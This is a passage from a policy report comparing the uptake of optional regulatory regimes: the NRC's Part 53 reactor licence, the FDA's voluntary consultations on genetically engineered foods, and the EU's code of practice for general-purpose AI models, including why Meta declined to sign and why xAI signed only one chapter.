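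Part 53 relaxes other requirements for plants that pose less risk. If a plant can limit an accident without human help, its operators may work under a general licence instead of applying to the NRC individually. Companies can load fuel at the factory, run some operations remotely, and propose sites in populated areas by weighing the risks to society against the benefits. They can also base their insurance on their own estimate of clean-up costs instead of buying at least $1.06 billion of cover.

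These changes don't reduce the burden of proof. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the applicant still needs rigorous analysis, and now has to defend an overall safety argument instead of showing compliance rule by rule.

### How drafting with industry changed the rule

NRC staff began discussing the rule in public in September 2020 and released the text in pieces. The NRC's 2022 draft, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, records 17 public meetings and another 16 with the agency's expert advisory committee. Of the 126 letters the staff received by the end of August 2022, 73 came from licence holders, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association) and other industry groups.

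The first drafts put probabilistic risk assessment at the centre of every application, which some designers thought was excessive for a simple reactor. Others objected because they planned to sell in countries that require a more traditional analysis and did not want to prepare both. The staff responded by adding a second framework, based on the traditional analysis, that used risk assessment mainly as a check.

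The second framework did not last. The Breakthrough Institute describes the version that the NRC proposed in October 2024 as strictly based on probabilistic risk assessment. That proposal drew 158 comments, some of which criticized the earlier drafts as too rigid. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025) found broad agreement among participants on the main topics needing revision. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that when the agency announced the final rule in March 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it addressed many complaints about earlier versions, which some parties had considered unusable.

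The Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association, largely agreed. In its slides, *New Regulatory Frameworks*, Facemire (2026) judged that the rule settled many but not all of the main issues in the association's comments. The table combines that assessment with the Breakthrough Institute's.

| Issue in the drafts | Final rule | Objection met? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment as the only method | Applicants can use other systematic methods | Yes, but guidance on them is unfinished |
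| Numerical health objectives as requirements | The NRC removed them as requirements but still refers to them | Partly |
| A duty to design for radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" | No such design requirement | Yes |
| Two independent physical safeguards against a chain reaction in factory-fuelled reactors | More general wording | Yes |
| Security rules that ignored differences in risk | Three levels of security, depending on what an attack could cause | Yes |
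| Inflexible requirements for several layers of protection | Largely unchanged | No |
| No clear way to move a project from Part 50 or 52 | No formal procedure | No |
| A four-year degree for engineering experts who support operators | Unchanged | No |

Industry had unusual influence over Part 53 because the rule was optional. Companies that disliked it could keep using the older routes, so a complaint that a draft was unusable was also a warning that they would not use it. In that case, the NRC would have spent more than five years on a procedure with no users.

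The flexibility that companies asked for and won created some of the uncertainty that may now keep them away from the new licence. When the NRC replaced a fixed requirement with a flexible one, it removed a known pass mark. The final rule does not specify exactly how safe a reactor must be, and the Breakthrough Institute expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks to reduce their risk.

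Both assessments judge the rule mainly by how useful it is to developers. The NRC says that Part 53 keeps the public as safe as the older rules do, but no plant has yet operated under it.

### Who has chosen which route

The first developers of advanced reactors had to use the older routes because Part 53 did not exist. X-energy and the chemical company Dow plan four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, and the project's construction permit application used Part 50. In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), completed in October, staff recommended that the commission make the safety findings needed for the permit. The NRC (2026) also announced its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, its third permit for an advanced reactor in 2026.

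Other companies have chosen Part 52. NuScale obtained approval for a light-water design in May 2025. Hadron Energy, which is developing a very small light-water reactor, told the NRC in 2025 that it would seek a design approval and then a manufacturing licence under Part 52.

| Developer | Type of reactor | Route | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-energy and Dow | Gas-cooled | Part 50 | Staff recommended the safety findings for a permit, October 2026 |
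| TerraPower | Sodium-cooled | Part 50 | Plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028 |
| NuScale | Light-water | Part 52 | Design approved, May 2025 |
| Hadron Energy | Light-water microreactor | Part 52 | Preparing to apply, 2025 |
| Saltfoss | Molten-salt | Part 53 | Plans to submit an engagement plan in early 2027 |
| Thorium Atomics | Other advanced design | Part 53 | Early talks with the NRC, August 2026 |

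Apparently no one had applied under Part 53 by late 2026. The NRC has not published a count, but its *Advanced Reactor Landscape Commission Meeting* (2026), slides from July 21, lists five applications under review and labels none of them Part 53. In November Saltfoss still believed it would be the first advanced reactor developer to get a licence under the new rules, and it had only just told the agency that it wanted to begin talks. One possible exception is Blue Energy, which filed the first part of a construction permit application in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Blue Energy submits first construction application to NRC* (2026). Both Part 50 and Part 53 offer such permits.

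More companies have expressed interest. Jeremy Bowen, a senior NRC official, said in March 2026 that "several advanced reactor developers and potential applicants" had told the agency they were interested in using Part 53. AMPERA, a startup working on a thorium microreactor, publicly welcomed the rule, Tomorrow's World Today reports. Expressing interest doesn't count as use, because a company can do so in a letter with little effort and still choose another route when it applies. Bowen was also promoting his own agency's rule.

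A count of zero is also weak evidence that developers have rejected Part 53. They could not file before April 29, and an application takes years to prepare. TerraPower held more than 60 meetings with the NRC before it applied for a construction permit in 2024. Almost any developer that filed in the first seven months would have had to plan its application while the rule was still changing.

### Why a developer may stay with an older route

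A company that already has approvals under Part 50 or 52 would lose some of their value by switching to Part 53. It can reuse its technical information, but it cannot directly cite the earlier approvals in a Part 53 application. Under an NRC rule from October 2026, applicants under either Part 50 or Part 53 can draw directly on the government's authorisation of a demonstration reactor built for the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The NRC could presumably have written a similar provision for approvals under its own older licensing rules.

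TerraPower intends to use Part 50 for its operating licence in Wyoming, but it told the NRC in July 2026 that it was weighing the pros and cons of the newer Part 53 rules. It had already prepared reviewers for its first application with 15 topical reports and several training sessions. "The more they knew, the faster the reviews went," said George Wilson, a TerraPower executive, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. Much of that knowledge concerns the reactor and would carry over to Part 53, but reviewers would still have to learn how to apply the new criteria to the reactor.

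The older routes are also faster than their reputation suggests. Seven completed reviews took an average of 16 months and cost an average of $6.6m, according to the NRC's July slides. Bowen expects approvals under Part 53 to take 18 months or less, so the new route may save little or no review time. The comparison is loose because a construction permit under Part 50 is only the first of two approvals, and Bowen's 18 months may cover more than that first step.

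Bowen also said that Part 53 could cut the cost of an application by half or more. In a 2023 draft analysis, the NRC estimated net savings of $53.6m to $68.2m for the agency and industry from a single applicant. Since a recent review cost only $6.6m, most of that saving would have to come from elsewhere, probably the company's own work. The estimate also predates the final rule by three years.

Companies that want to apply soon will have to work with incomplete guidance. The NRC published nine guidance documents with the rule and promised more. In June 2026, Facemire listed the documents still missing, including the guide to preparing a Part 53 application, the staff's guide to reviewing one, and final guidance on the alternatives to probabilistic risk assessment. In his slides, he advises companies to avoid Part 53 if they need "near-term regulatory certainty" or lack the safety analysis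 to support it.

The first applicant will help to fill these gaps at its own expense. Its exchanges with the NRC will show later applicants what kind of evidence is enough. Each developer therefore has a reason to let another go first, since the first could lose a lot of money if the process delays its power plant.

Suppose Part 53 would save a developer $20m compared with Part 50, but its unclear criteria create a 50% chance of an extra year's delay, which would cost $60m. The expected cost of delay is $30m, so the developer would be $10m better off on average with Part 50. If another company's approval reduced the chance of delay to 20%, the expected cost would fall to $12m, and Part 53 would save the developer $8m on average.

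Congress has tried to offset this disadvantage with the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which provides an award to cover the licensing costs of the first applicant to get through Part 53. If the award were worth $6.6m, the average cost of recent reviews, the developer in the example would still be $3.4m worse off by going first. The award does not help a company that expects to finish second, but it may attract a company that was close to applying anyway. Saltfoss already advertises its hope of being first.

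The default routes may improve further. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that may be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The NRC is also phasing out the aircraft study in Part 50, which removes one of Part 53's advantages. A developer comparing the routes has to guess what the rules for each will be when it applies.

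### A further option for microreactors

In May 2026 the NRC proposed another optional route, Part 57, for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would do little harm. To qualify, a reactor must contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, and a severe accident must not expose people in public areas to more than 1 rem. A company applies for its construction permit and operating licence together, so it needs a finished design.

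In return, it can skip probabilistic risk assessment and analyse a single worst-case accident. Facemire expects a review to take six to nine months for the first reactor of a design and only weeks for later copies. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet.

Part 57 could draw away some of the companies most likely to want Part 53. The smallest reactors often differ most from the large plants the older rules were written for, so their developers have the most to gain from a new approach. Several microreactor developers announced plans to use Part 57 while it was still a proposal, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*. Facemire recommends Part 53 for reactors that are not large light-water designs and do not qualify for Part 57, which leaves Part 53 with a smaller market.

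The proposal also gives microreactor developers another reason to wait, because one that filed under Part 53 in the summer of 2026 might have found a quicker route open a few months later. Facemire thought Part 57 could be available as early as November. It was probably not final by October 28, because on that date *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described the rule on demonstration reactors as the first major change completed under the president's 2025 order to speed up licensing.

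### What applications could show by 2028

In July 2026 the NRC expected more than 20 applications over the next two years. The share that use Part 53 will be hard to interpret unless researchers separate out the companies that had a real choice. Suppose the NRC receives 20 applications, of which five continue projects begun under the older rules, five are for light-water reactors, and four are for microreactors that suit Part 57. If three of the remaining six use Part 53, its uptake is 15% across all applications but 50% among the companies it suits best.

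If missing guidance is the main obstacle, more developers should choose the optional licence soon after the NRC publishes the remaining documents. Developers in early talks with the agency would provide the clearest evidence, because they have no older approvals to lose. If they still choose Part 50 once the guidance is complete, missing guidance cannot be the whole explanation.

Developers might still be waiting for a precedent, and two years is probably too short to test that. Saltfoss does not plan to submit even its engagement plan until early 2027. If a first application arrived in mid-2027 and the review took 18 months, the NRC would decide around the end of 2028, after the period its forecast covers. Low use until then could mean that developers fear going first or, more simply, that Part 53 offers too little over the older routes. After the first approval, applications should increase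 if developers were waiting for it, and stay low if the benefit is too small.

If a developer with a Part 50 permit switched to Part 53, that would be stronger evidence that developers value the new pathway than a newcomer's filing, because the permit holder would give up the direct use of its earlier approvals. The clearest upcoming case is TerraPower's choice of pathway for its operating licence, due by March 2028.

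## Voluntary safety consultations on genetically engineered crops

Companies that develop genetically engineered crops in the United States consult the FDA about the food before they sell it, although no law requires them to. Unlike the new reactor licence, this older procedure has had almost complete participation for three decades. Scientists create these crops by inserting genes, often from another species, for example to help corn resist insects. Engineered varieties made up about 80% of the corn and 92% of the soybeans planted in the United States in 2008, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008).

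### The 1992 policy and the consultation procedure

In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from engineered plants much like any other food. The developer is responsible for the food's safety and normally needs no permission from the agency to sell it. The main exception is food containing a new substance that experts do not generally recognise as safe. The law treats it as a food additive, which the FDA must approve before it can be used. The agency presumed that the inserted DNA itself was safe. It also thought a new protein was unlikely to raise a safety question if people already ate similar proteins in similar amounts.

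A developer can apply these tests itself, but the FDA advised companies to consult it before going to market. The FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) describes an early consultation about the Flavr Savr tomato, which Calgene had engineered to soften slowly. The tomato also carried a gene for resistance to two antibiotics, which raised questions the FDA had not faced before in food. The consultation led Calgene to file a food additive petition, which the agency approved in May 1994.

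The FDA (1997) then set out a two-stage procedure. In the initial consultation, the developer can ask the agency's scientists which safety questions it needs to answer. After finishing its own assessment, the developer submits a summary. The summary covers the source and function of the inserted genes, the proteins they produce, any reason to suspect that those proteins are toxic or cause allergies, and how the food's nutrients and natural toxicants compare with those of an ordinary variety.

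An FDA team looks for gaps in the summary and can ask for more information. The team normally includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist. It "does not conduct a comprehensive scientific review" of the developer's data. It considers whether any unresolved issue, such as a new allergen, would justify legal action if the food went on sale.

The FDA ends the process with a letter stating that it has no questions about the developer's assessment. The letter is not an approval. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* explains that the letter also reminds the developer of its continuing legal duty to ensure the food is safe.

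### Who took part

By January 2001 the FDA had completed more than 45 consultations, and it believed that every developer of an engineered food on the American market had consulted it first. The agency could not count foods it had not been told about, but selling one secretly would have been difficult because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also oversaw engineered crops, and the EPA oversaw those that produced their own pesticides.

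Participation appears to have stayed high. The American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025), a guide for developers, puts the total number of consultations at about 200 and estimates that they cover nearly all engineered crops sold for food. The file numbers in FDA's *Recently Published Biotechnology Consultations* had reached 202 by June 2025. Five numbers between 154 and 202 have no entry, so the number of completed consultations is slightly lower.

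Only 11 companies and three universities had completed consultations by 2001, and most of the companies were large multinationals. A company that expected to return with another crop had a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. Large AI developers, nearly all of which take part in government testing, may have a similar reason to cooperate.

### The proposal to make notice compulsory

In January 2001, after holding three public meetings in 1999 and receiving more than 35,000 written comments, the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. One concern was whether companies would keep consulting the agency voluntarily. The FDA acknowledged that a firm "could bypass" the voluntary process, and it expected future crops to raise more complex questions. It also expected to know less about engineered foods from abroad as more countries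 adopted the technology.

GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) reported that the FDA hoped to finish the rule as early as fiscal year 2003. The agency never finished it. High participation had weakened the case for a mandate, and in 2008 FDA officials told GAO that the rule might no longer be necessary because the voluntary process was working well and fully protected public health.

Developers consulted the FDA before the agency proposed this rule and continued after the proposal lapsed, so the threat of the rule cannot explain why they did so.

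### Why developers came

Nobody seems to have surveyed developers on their reasons for consulting. The best-supported explanation is that it cost them little extra. The law already prohibits unsafe or mislabelled food, so a developer needs much of the same safety information whether or not it consults. The FDA therefore counted only the paperwork when it estimated what the compulsory notice would cost a company that would not otherwise have consulted. The estimate was 274.5 hours of work at $78 an hour, or $21,411. The hourly rate came from only three companies, but even a much higher one would have made little difference to a large developer. Breakthrough Institute's *USDA Regulations Stifle Innovation* cites a total cost of $115 million for bringing a new engineered trait to market in several countries, 29% of it for regulatory science.

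Some of that science probably served other regulators too, though not all of it, because the EPA judged the safety of pesticidal proteins in food while the FDA looked at the rest of the plant. Still, BIO (2017), the biotechnology industry's trade association, told the FDA that its members did not find the information requests unduly burdensome. This is fairly strong evidence, because an industry group would normally have good reason to complain about paperwork.

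The other drawbacks in the inequality were also small. Very few submissions contained confidential information, so the disclosure risk was small, and consulting about one crop did not commit a developer to anything for the next.

Demand from buyers and the public is the next best explanation. According to GAO, the biotechnology industry recognised in the early 1990s that it needed FDA oversight to ensure public confidence, and the 1992 policy was partly a response to this. The demand came before the consultations, which is consistent with this explanation.

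Export markets gave developers another reason to want official support. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, explains that American farmers often cannot plant an engineered crop until the main importing countries have approved it, because foreign ports might otherwise reject shipments that contain it. In 2006 several countries refused American rice after the USDA announced that traces of an unauthorised engineered variety had got into ordinary supplies. The rice export market was worth $1.3 billion.

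It is less certain that buyers wanted the FDA's letter in particular. The American Seed Trade Association lists confidence along the supply chain and "a degree of international credibility" among the benefits of consulting the agency. Breakthrough Institute's *Trump Has an Opportunity to Modernize Agricultural Biotechnology Regulations* proposes a voluntary USDA confirmation for developers that need a document to show importers. But neither names a grain buyer that refused a crop for lacking the letter. Many importing countries also run their own approval systems, so the letter could support an application there but not replace it.

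Consultation cost so little that even a weak preference among buyers could have been enough to persuade developers to take part. Suppose a company expects a new corn variety to earn $50m. If skipping the consultation added a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing those earnings, the expected loss would be $25,000, more than the FDA's estimate of the cost of preparing a notice. High participation probably also encouraged more participation, since a company that skipped the consultation would have stood out. Developers told the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that consultation had become "a de facto requirement".

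The FDA's power to act against unsafe food is well documented, but there is less evidence that this power influenced developers. The agency can seek seizure of illegal food, a court order against the seller, or prosecution. But it has the same powers over food from conventionally bred plants, whose developers do not routinely consult it. The threat of enforcement was probably stronger for engineered crops because their legal status was less certain. If the FDA decided after a launch that a new protein was an unapproved additive, the food would be illegal. A consultation could settle that question before farmers planted the crop. The threat remained largely untested, since apparently no developer had skipped the process.

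### The StarLink recall

A recall in 2000 showed how expensive an unapproved variety could be. StarLink, a type of corn from Aventis, produced its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. According to Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case*, the EPA approved it in 1998 only for animal feed and industrial uses, because nobody had established whether the protein could cause allergies in people. But American grain traders routinely mix corn from many farms, and no reliable system kept StarLink separate.

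In September 2000, traces of StarLink corn were found in taco shells made by Kraft Foods. *The StarLink Situation* (Harl, Ginder and colleagues) reports that this led to a costly recall, and that a second followed in October for shells sold by Safeway. The EPA (2000) announced that the USDA would buy that year's StarLink crop from farmers and that Aventis would reimburse the USDA. Aventis estimated that its entire clean-up programme would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, according to WRAL TechWire. More than 40 people reported adverse effects, but government blood tests did not link any of the reactions to the StarLink protein.

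The effect on exports was smaller than it first appeared. *StarLink* (Lin, Price and Allen, 2002) attributed most of the fall in corn exports to Japan and South Korea to other causes, such as large harvests in Argentina and Brazil. But the recall imposed costs on other companies. *The economic impact of StarLink corn* (Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss, 2005) found that grain handlers had to pay to keep StarLink out of food corn and shipments to Japan, which reduced farmers' revenue.

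The StarLink recall is the weakest explanation for why developers consulted the FDA, because they had already been doing so for six years. Aventis had also not avoided regulators, since all three agencies oversaw StarLink. The problem was that the EPA had approved the corn for one use and could not keep it out of another, and the agency stopped granting such split approvals afterwards. The recall may have helped keep participation high by making food companies and exporters more cautious, but there is no direct evidence of this.

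### Reliance on the developer's own data

Critics object that the FDA depends on tests that the developer designs, runs and summarises. The procedure is only guidance, so the agency cannot use it to compel a company to provide more information. The agency can withhold the letter, but the company could still legally sell the food unless the food broke some other rule.

Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics*, argues that the FDA based its 1992 policy on knowledge with critical gaps. The agency accepted that engineering could cause unintended changes in a plant, but it could not identify methods companies could use to screen for unexpected allergens and toxicants. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, called for a formal approval process with public comment and detailed published assessments. In CSPI's *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety*,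 its scientist Doug Gurian-Sherman argued that companies should want this too, because the public would trust engineered food only if the government had approved it.

Defenders reply that the tests are sound and that food from conventionally bred plants gets no routine review. The experts GAO consulted in 2002, including some from consumer groups, agreed that the tests were adequate for assessing safety. The FDA also looked more closely at foods that were more novel. But some of the experts wanted the agency to randomly check companies' data and explain its decisions more clearly. GAO recommended both changes, and the FDA agreed.

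One case supports both sides of the debate over voluntary consultations. A company added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to improve their protein content for animal feed. Its own tests showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts would react to the soybeans, and the company never sold them. The tests caught the problem, but only because the company chose the right test and acted on the result. A random check of the data might catch a company that misreported its results, but not one that never tested for a problem.

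The consultation therefore fits the participation paradox seen in the environmental programmes. Almost all developers took part, partly because it required little beyond what a careful developer would have done anyway.

### Gene-edited crops and smaller developers

Gene editing changes a plant's existing DNA, often without adding genes from another species. The FDA completed its first consultation on a gene-edited plant, a soybean with altered oil, in February 2019. In February 2024 it issued guidance offering developers a simpler option, a voluntary meeting, for plants unlikely to raise safety questions. The agency still recommends a full consultation if the editing adds new genes, makes a protein resemble a known allergen, increases harmful substances, or changes the food's nutritional value or use.

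| | Full consultation | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | A summary of its safety assessment | A presentation, usually without new data on the product |
| Time | Often more than a year | About three to six weeks to arrange, then three to six months until the FDA lists it |
| How it ends | A letter stating that the FDA has no questions | An internal FDA memo and an entry on a public list |

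The times in the table come from the American Seed Trade Association and from Breakthrough Institute's *FDA Under Trump Should Continue Streamlining Regulations for New Plant Varieties*. The latter reports that six products have used the meetings so far, from smaller developers and a wider range of crops than before. By contrast, corn, soybeans, cotton and canola account for 31 of the 44 full consultations in the FDA's recent list.

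It is unclear whether participation has held for gene-edited crops. Nobody has published a count of the gene-edited crops on the market, so an uptake rate can't be calculated from the six meetings. Developers also seem to have less reason to consult on these crops. A small company with a new salad green may have no export market to protect, and a year's delay could cost it far more than the paperwork. Developers told the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that the whole regulatory system, not just the FDA's part, was a barrier for small companies. Some said they were moving research to countries such as Argentina and Brazil.

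The meetings make taking part easier, but the developer gets no letter to show to buyers. If the FDA recommends a full consultation after a meeting, the developer can decline. If buyers care about the letter, some developers should choose a full consultation even when the FDA considers a meeting enough, so developers' choices could show how much the letter is worth.

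## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

American crop developers consult the FDA voluntarily. By contrast, developers of general-purpose AI models must comply with the European Union's AI Act to sell in the EU, though they can choose how to show that they comply. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that these developers may sign. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

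The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires the company to document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. All these duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

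### The three chapters

Independent experts drafted the code in three chapters. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the first two apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

The transparency chapter is the simplest. It provides a standard form for a company to record how it built the model and what the model can do. The company keeps the form up to date and shows the relevant parts to its customers. It also shows them, on request, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

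The copyright chapter covers how companies collect training data and what their models produce. A signatory promises not to get around paywalls, to respect website instructions that bar automated programs, and to take steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works. It must also exclude from its data collection any websites that authorities have identified as persistent pirates. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that the drafters dropped a requirement that developers check the source of copyrighted data they got from third parties.

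The safety and security chapter is the longest, with ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework, tests its models for four named risks (help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation) and reports the results to the AI Office. It normally must also bring in independent evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the eighth commitment requires a signatory to assign four separate responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

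### What signing changes

A senior executive can sign the code by completing a form and emailing it to the AI Office. In return, the European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement would focus on whether signatories followed the code. Its *General FAQ* describes what companies that decline to sign should expect.

| | Signatory | Company that declines |
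|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By reporting its own measures and explaining why they satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | No increase expected | Possibly more, throughout the life of the model |
| Incomplete compliance before August 2026 | The AI Office would assume good faith | No such promise |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | The same |

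The FAQ suggests that a company that declines to sign the code could submit a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the code's. The code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for companies that reject it.

A note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, described the treatment of signatories as a "potential safe harbour", but the European Commission promised leniency only for the first year. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply if it follows a formal European standard. This presumption does not cover the code, so the Commission could in principle still find that a signatory had broken the law. However, the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

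The drawbacks of signing also look small compared with those of declining. A company that declines may have to disclose more to the regulator than one that signs, so the disclosure risk (D in the inequality) could be negative. Lock-in is slight because a signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but will invite companies to sign any new version rather than bind them to it automatically. The main drawback is having to take any measures in the code that a company would not otherwise have taken to comply with the Act.

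### Who signed

As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Press reports from August 2025, such as Kroet (2025), gave a total of 26. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page the Commission keeps updating, shows that this figure was correct at the time but left out xAI.

| Date of the list | Signed all chapters | Signed one chapter | Changes since the previous list |
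|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | 26 | xAI | |
| April 2026 | 28 | xAI | Added Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa; Re-AuditIA gone |
| August 1, 2026 | 21 | xAI | Added AI Studio Delta; eight others gone |
| September 2026 | 21 | xAI | None |

Eight signatories on the European Commission's April 2026 list were missing from its August list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known model developer. The Commission gave no reason for the change, which came before enforcement began on August 2. The companies may have withdrawn to avoid attention from the regulator, or the AI Office may have removed organisations that had no general-purpose model and no plans for one, since only present and future providers can sign. Every large company on the April list was still listed in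 September: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories as of January 2026, and none of them appears on the September list. Their reasons are unclear, but they may expect little European revenue from their models or doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from them.

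The uptake rate is uncertain because nobody has published the number of companies that could sign the code. In August 2026 the Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 AI companies. If all of them were eligible to sign, the 21 companies that signed the copyright chapter make up at most about 70% of providers. If it is also true that none of the companies contacted had signed, that share is at most about 40%. Among the five frontier developers named at the start, three signed all the chapters, xAI signed one and Meta signed none.

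### Meta's objections

Meta announced on July 18, 2025, that it would not sign the code, according to Khayat, a lawyer at UGGC Avocats. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in a public post that Meta was refusing because the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act.

The second complaint is partly right. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code adds deadlines, such as two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act also doesn't mention a risk culture or the four risk responsibilities. But most of these measures specify how to carry out a duty that the Act states in general terms, so "far beyond" seems too strong. The Commission replies that the code is voluntary and a company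 can use other adequate means. That answers the legal point, but a company that has to explain each difference from the code is less free than the reply suggests.

The complaint about uncertainty also has some support. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission published a report on how to interpret the code's eighth commitment. The report concentrates on the division of risk responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". But refusing to sign does not reduce the uncertainty, because the company then has to work out what the Act's broader wording requires and hope that the AI Office agrees. Meta's stated reasons therefore better explain why it disliked the code than why it thought declining was safer.

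Meta's other possible motives can only be inferred. Copyright is an obvious candidate, because authors were suing Meta over pirated books in its training data. Digital Watch notes that copyright owners can sue signatories too, so signing would not have protected Meta, and its opponents might have quoted a written promise against it. But Meta could have rejected the copyright chapter and signed the other two, so copyright alone can't explain its decision.

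US politics may have made it less risky to refuse. MLex reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so a company that refused could expect some sympathy from the administration if it later had a dispute with the Commission. However, Google and Microsoft signed even though they could have expected the same sympathy.

Meta may also have seen value in waiting. The code has no deadline for signing, and in July 2025 fines were still a year away. This explanation weakened once enforcement began and Meta still did not sign.

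Meta does not object to every voluntary commitment. It signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission, and was among the companies covered in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Like the general-purpose code, the labelling code offers a way to comply with a binding duty, but it concerns what AI systems produce, not how companies train models or manage severe risks. Meta may therefore have objected to the contents of the general-purpose code, or it may have changed its mind about European codes as enforcement approached, since it signed the labelling code a year after declining the general-purpose one.

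### Why xAI signed only one chapter

In a post on X, xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreach. The European Commission wrote on its list of signatories that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means".

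xAI's charge of overreach is too broad. The Act itself requires developers to identify and respect copyright owners' refusals to let their work be used, so xAI has to do this whether or not it signs. xAI has a better case against the code's rules on excluding pirate sites and preventing infringing output, which are more specific than the Act. Its statement did not say which measures it meant. It may have wanted to protect its training data or to avoid the work of documenting it.

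The split is still informative, because the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three. Suppose a developer already has a safety framework close to what the code requires. Signing the safety chapter would mean changes costing €1m but save €3m it would otherwise spend proving compliance, for a net gain of €2m. Signing the copyright chapter would also save €3m, but the developer would have to give up data worth €10m to it, for a net loss of €7m. The developer would refuse the code if it had to accept all of it, but would sign the safety chapter if it could do so separately.

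Separate chapters can also mean that the regulator loses commitments it would get from an all-or-nothing code. If the safety chapter were worth €8m to the company, it would sign the whole code for a net gain of €1m. If it could choose between chapters, it would sign only the safety chapter and gain €8m.

### Why other developers signed

The companies that signed had some of the same complaints. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in July 2025 that the Act and the code risked slowing the development of AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Google signed anyway, saying it hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools. TechInformed reported that most of the biggest AI companies signed "despite their misgivings".

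Anthropic was more positive, saying the code advanced the transparency, safety and accountability it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to providing Europeans with capable and secure models. These statements are public relations as well as explanations, and none of them shows what a company would have done without the Act.

Legal convenience probably mattered at least as much. Google and Meta both criticised the code and faced the same law, but Google apparently decided that following a known text was better than defending its own approach. Companies that already had a safety framework also had less to change. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of how its existing safety, security and transparency work fitted the code. If the fit was as close as OpenAI suggested, the code may have required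 little new work from it, and its signature is weak evidence of how much the code requires companies to change.

The US administration's accusation of coercion is partly true, because a company that declined to sign could expect more questions from the regulator. But the Act created the legal duties, and the fines are the same for everyone. Meta still has not signed, which shows that a large American company could refuse.

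### What has happened since enforcement began

Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models started on August 2, 2026, as planned. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

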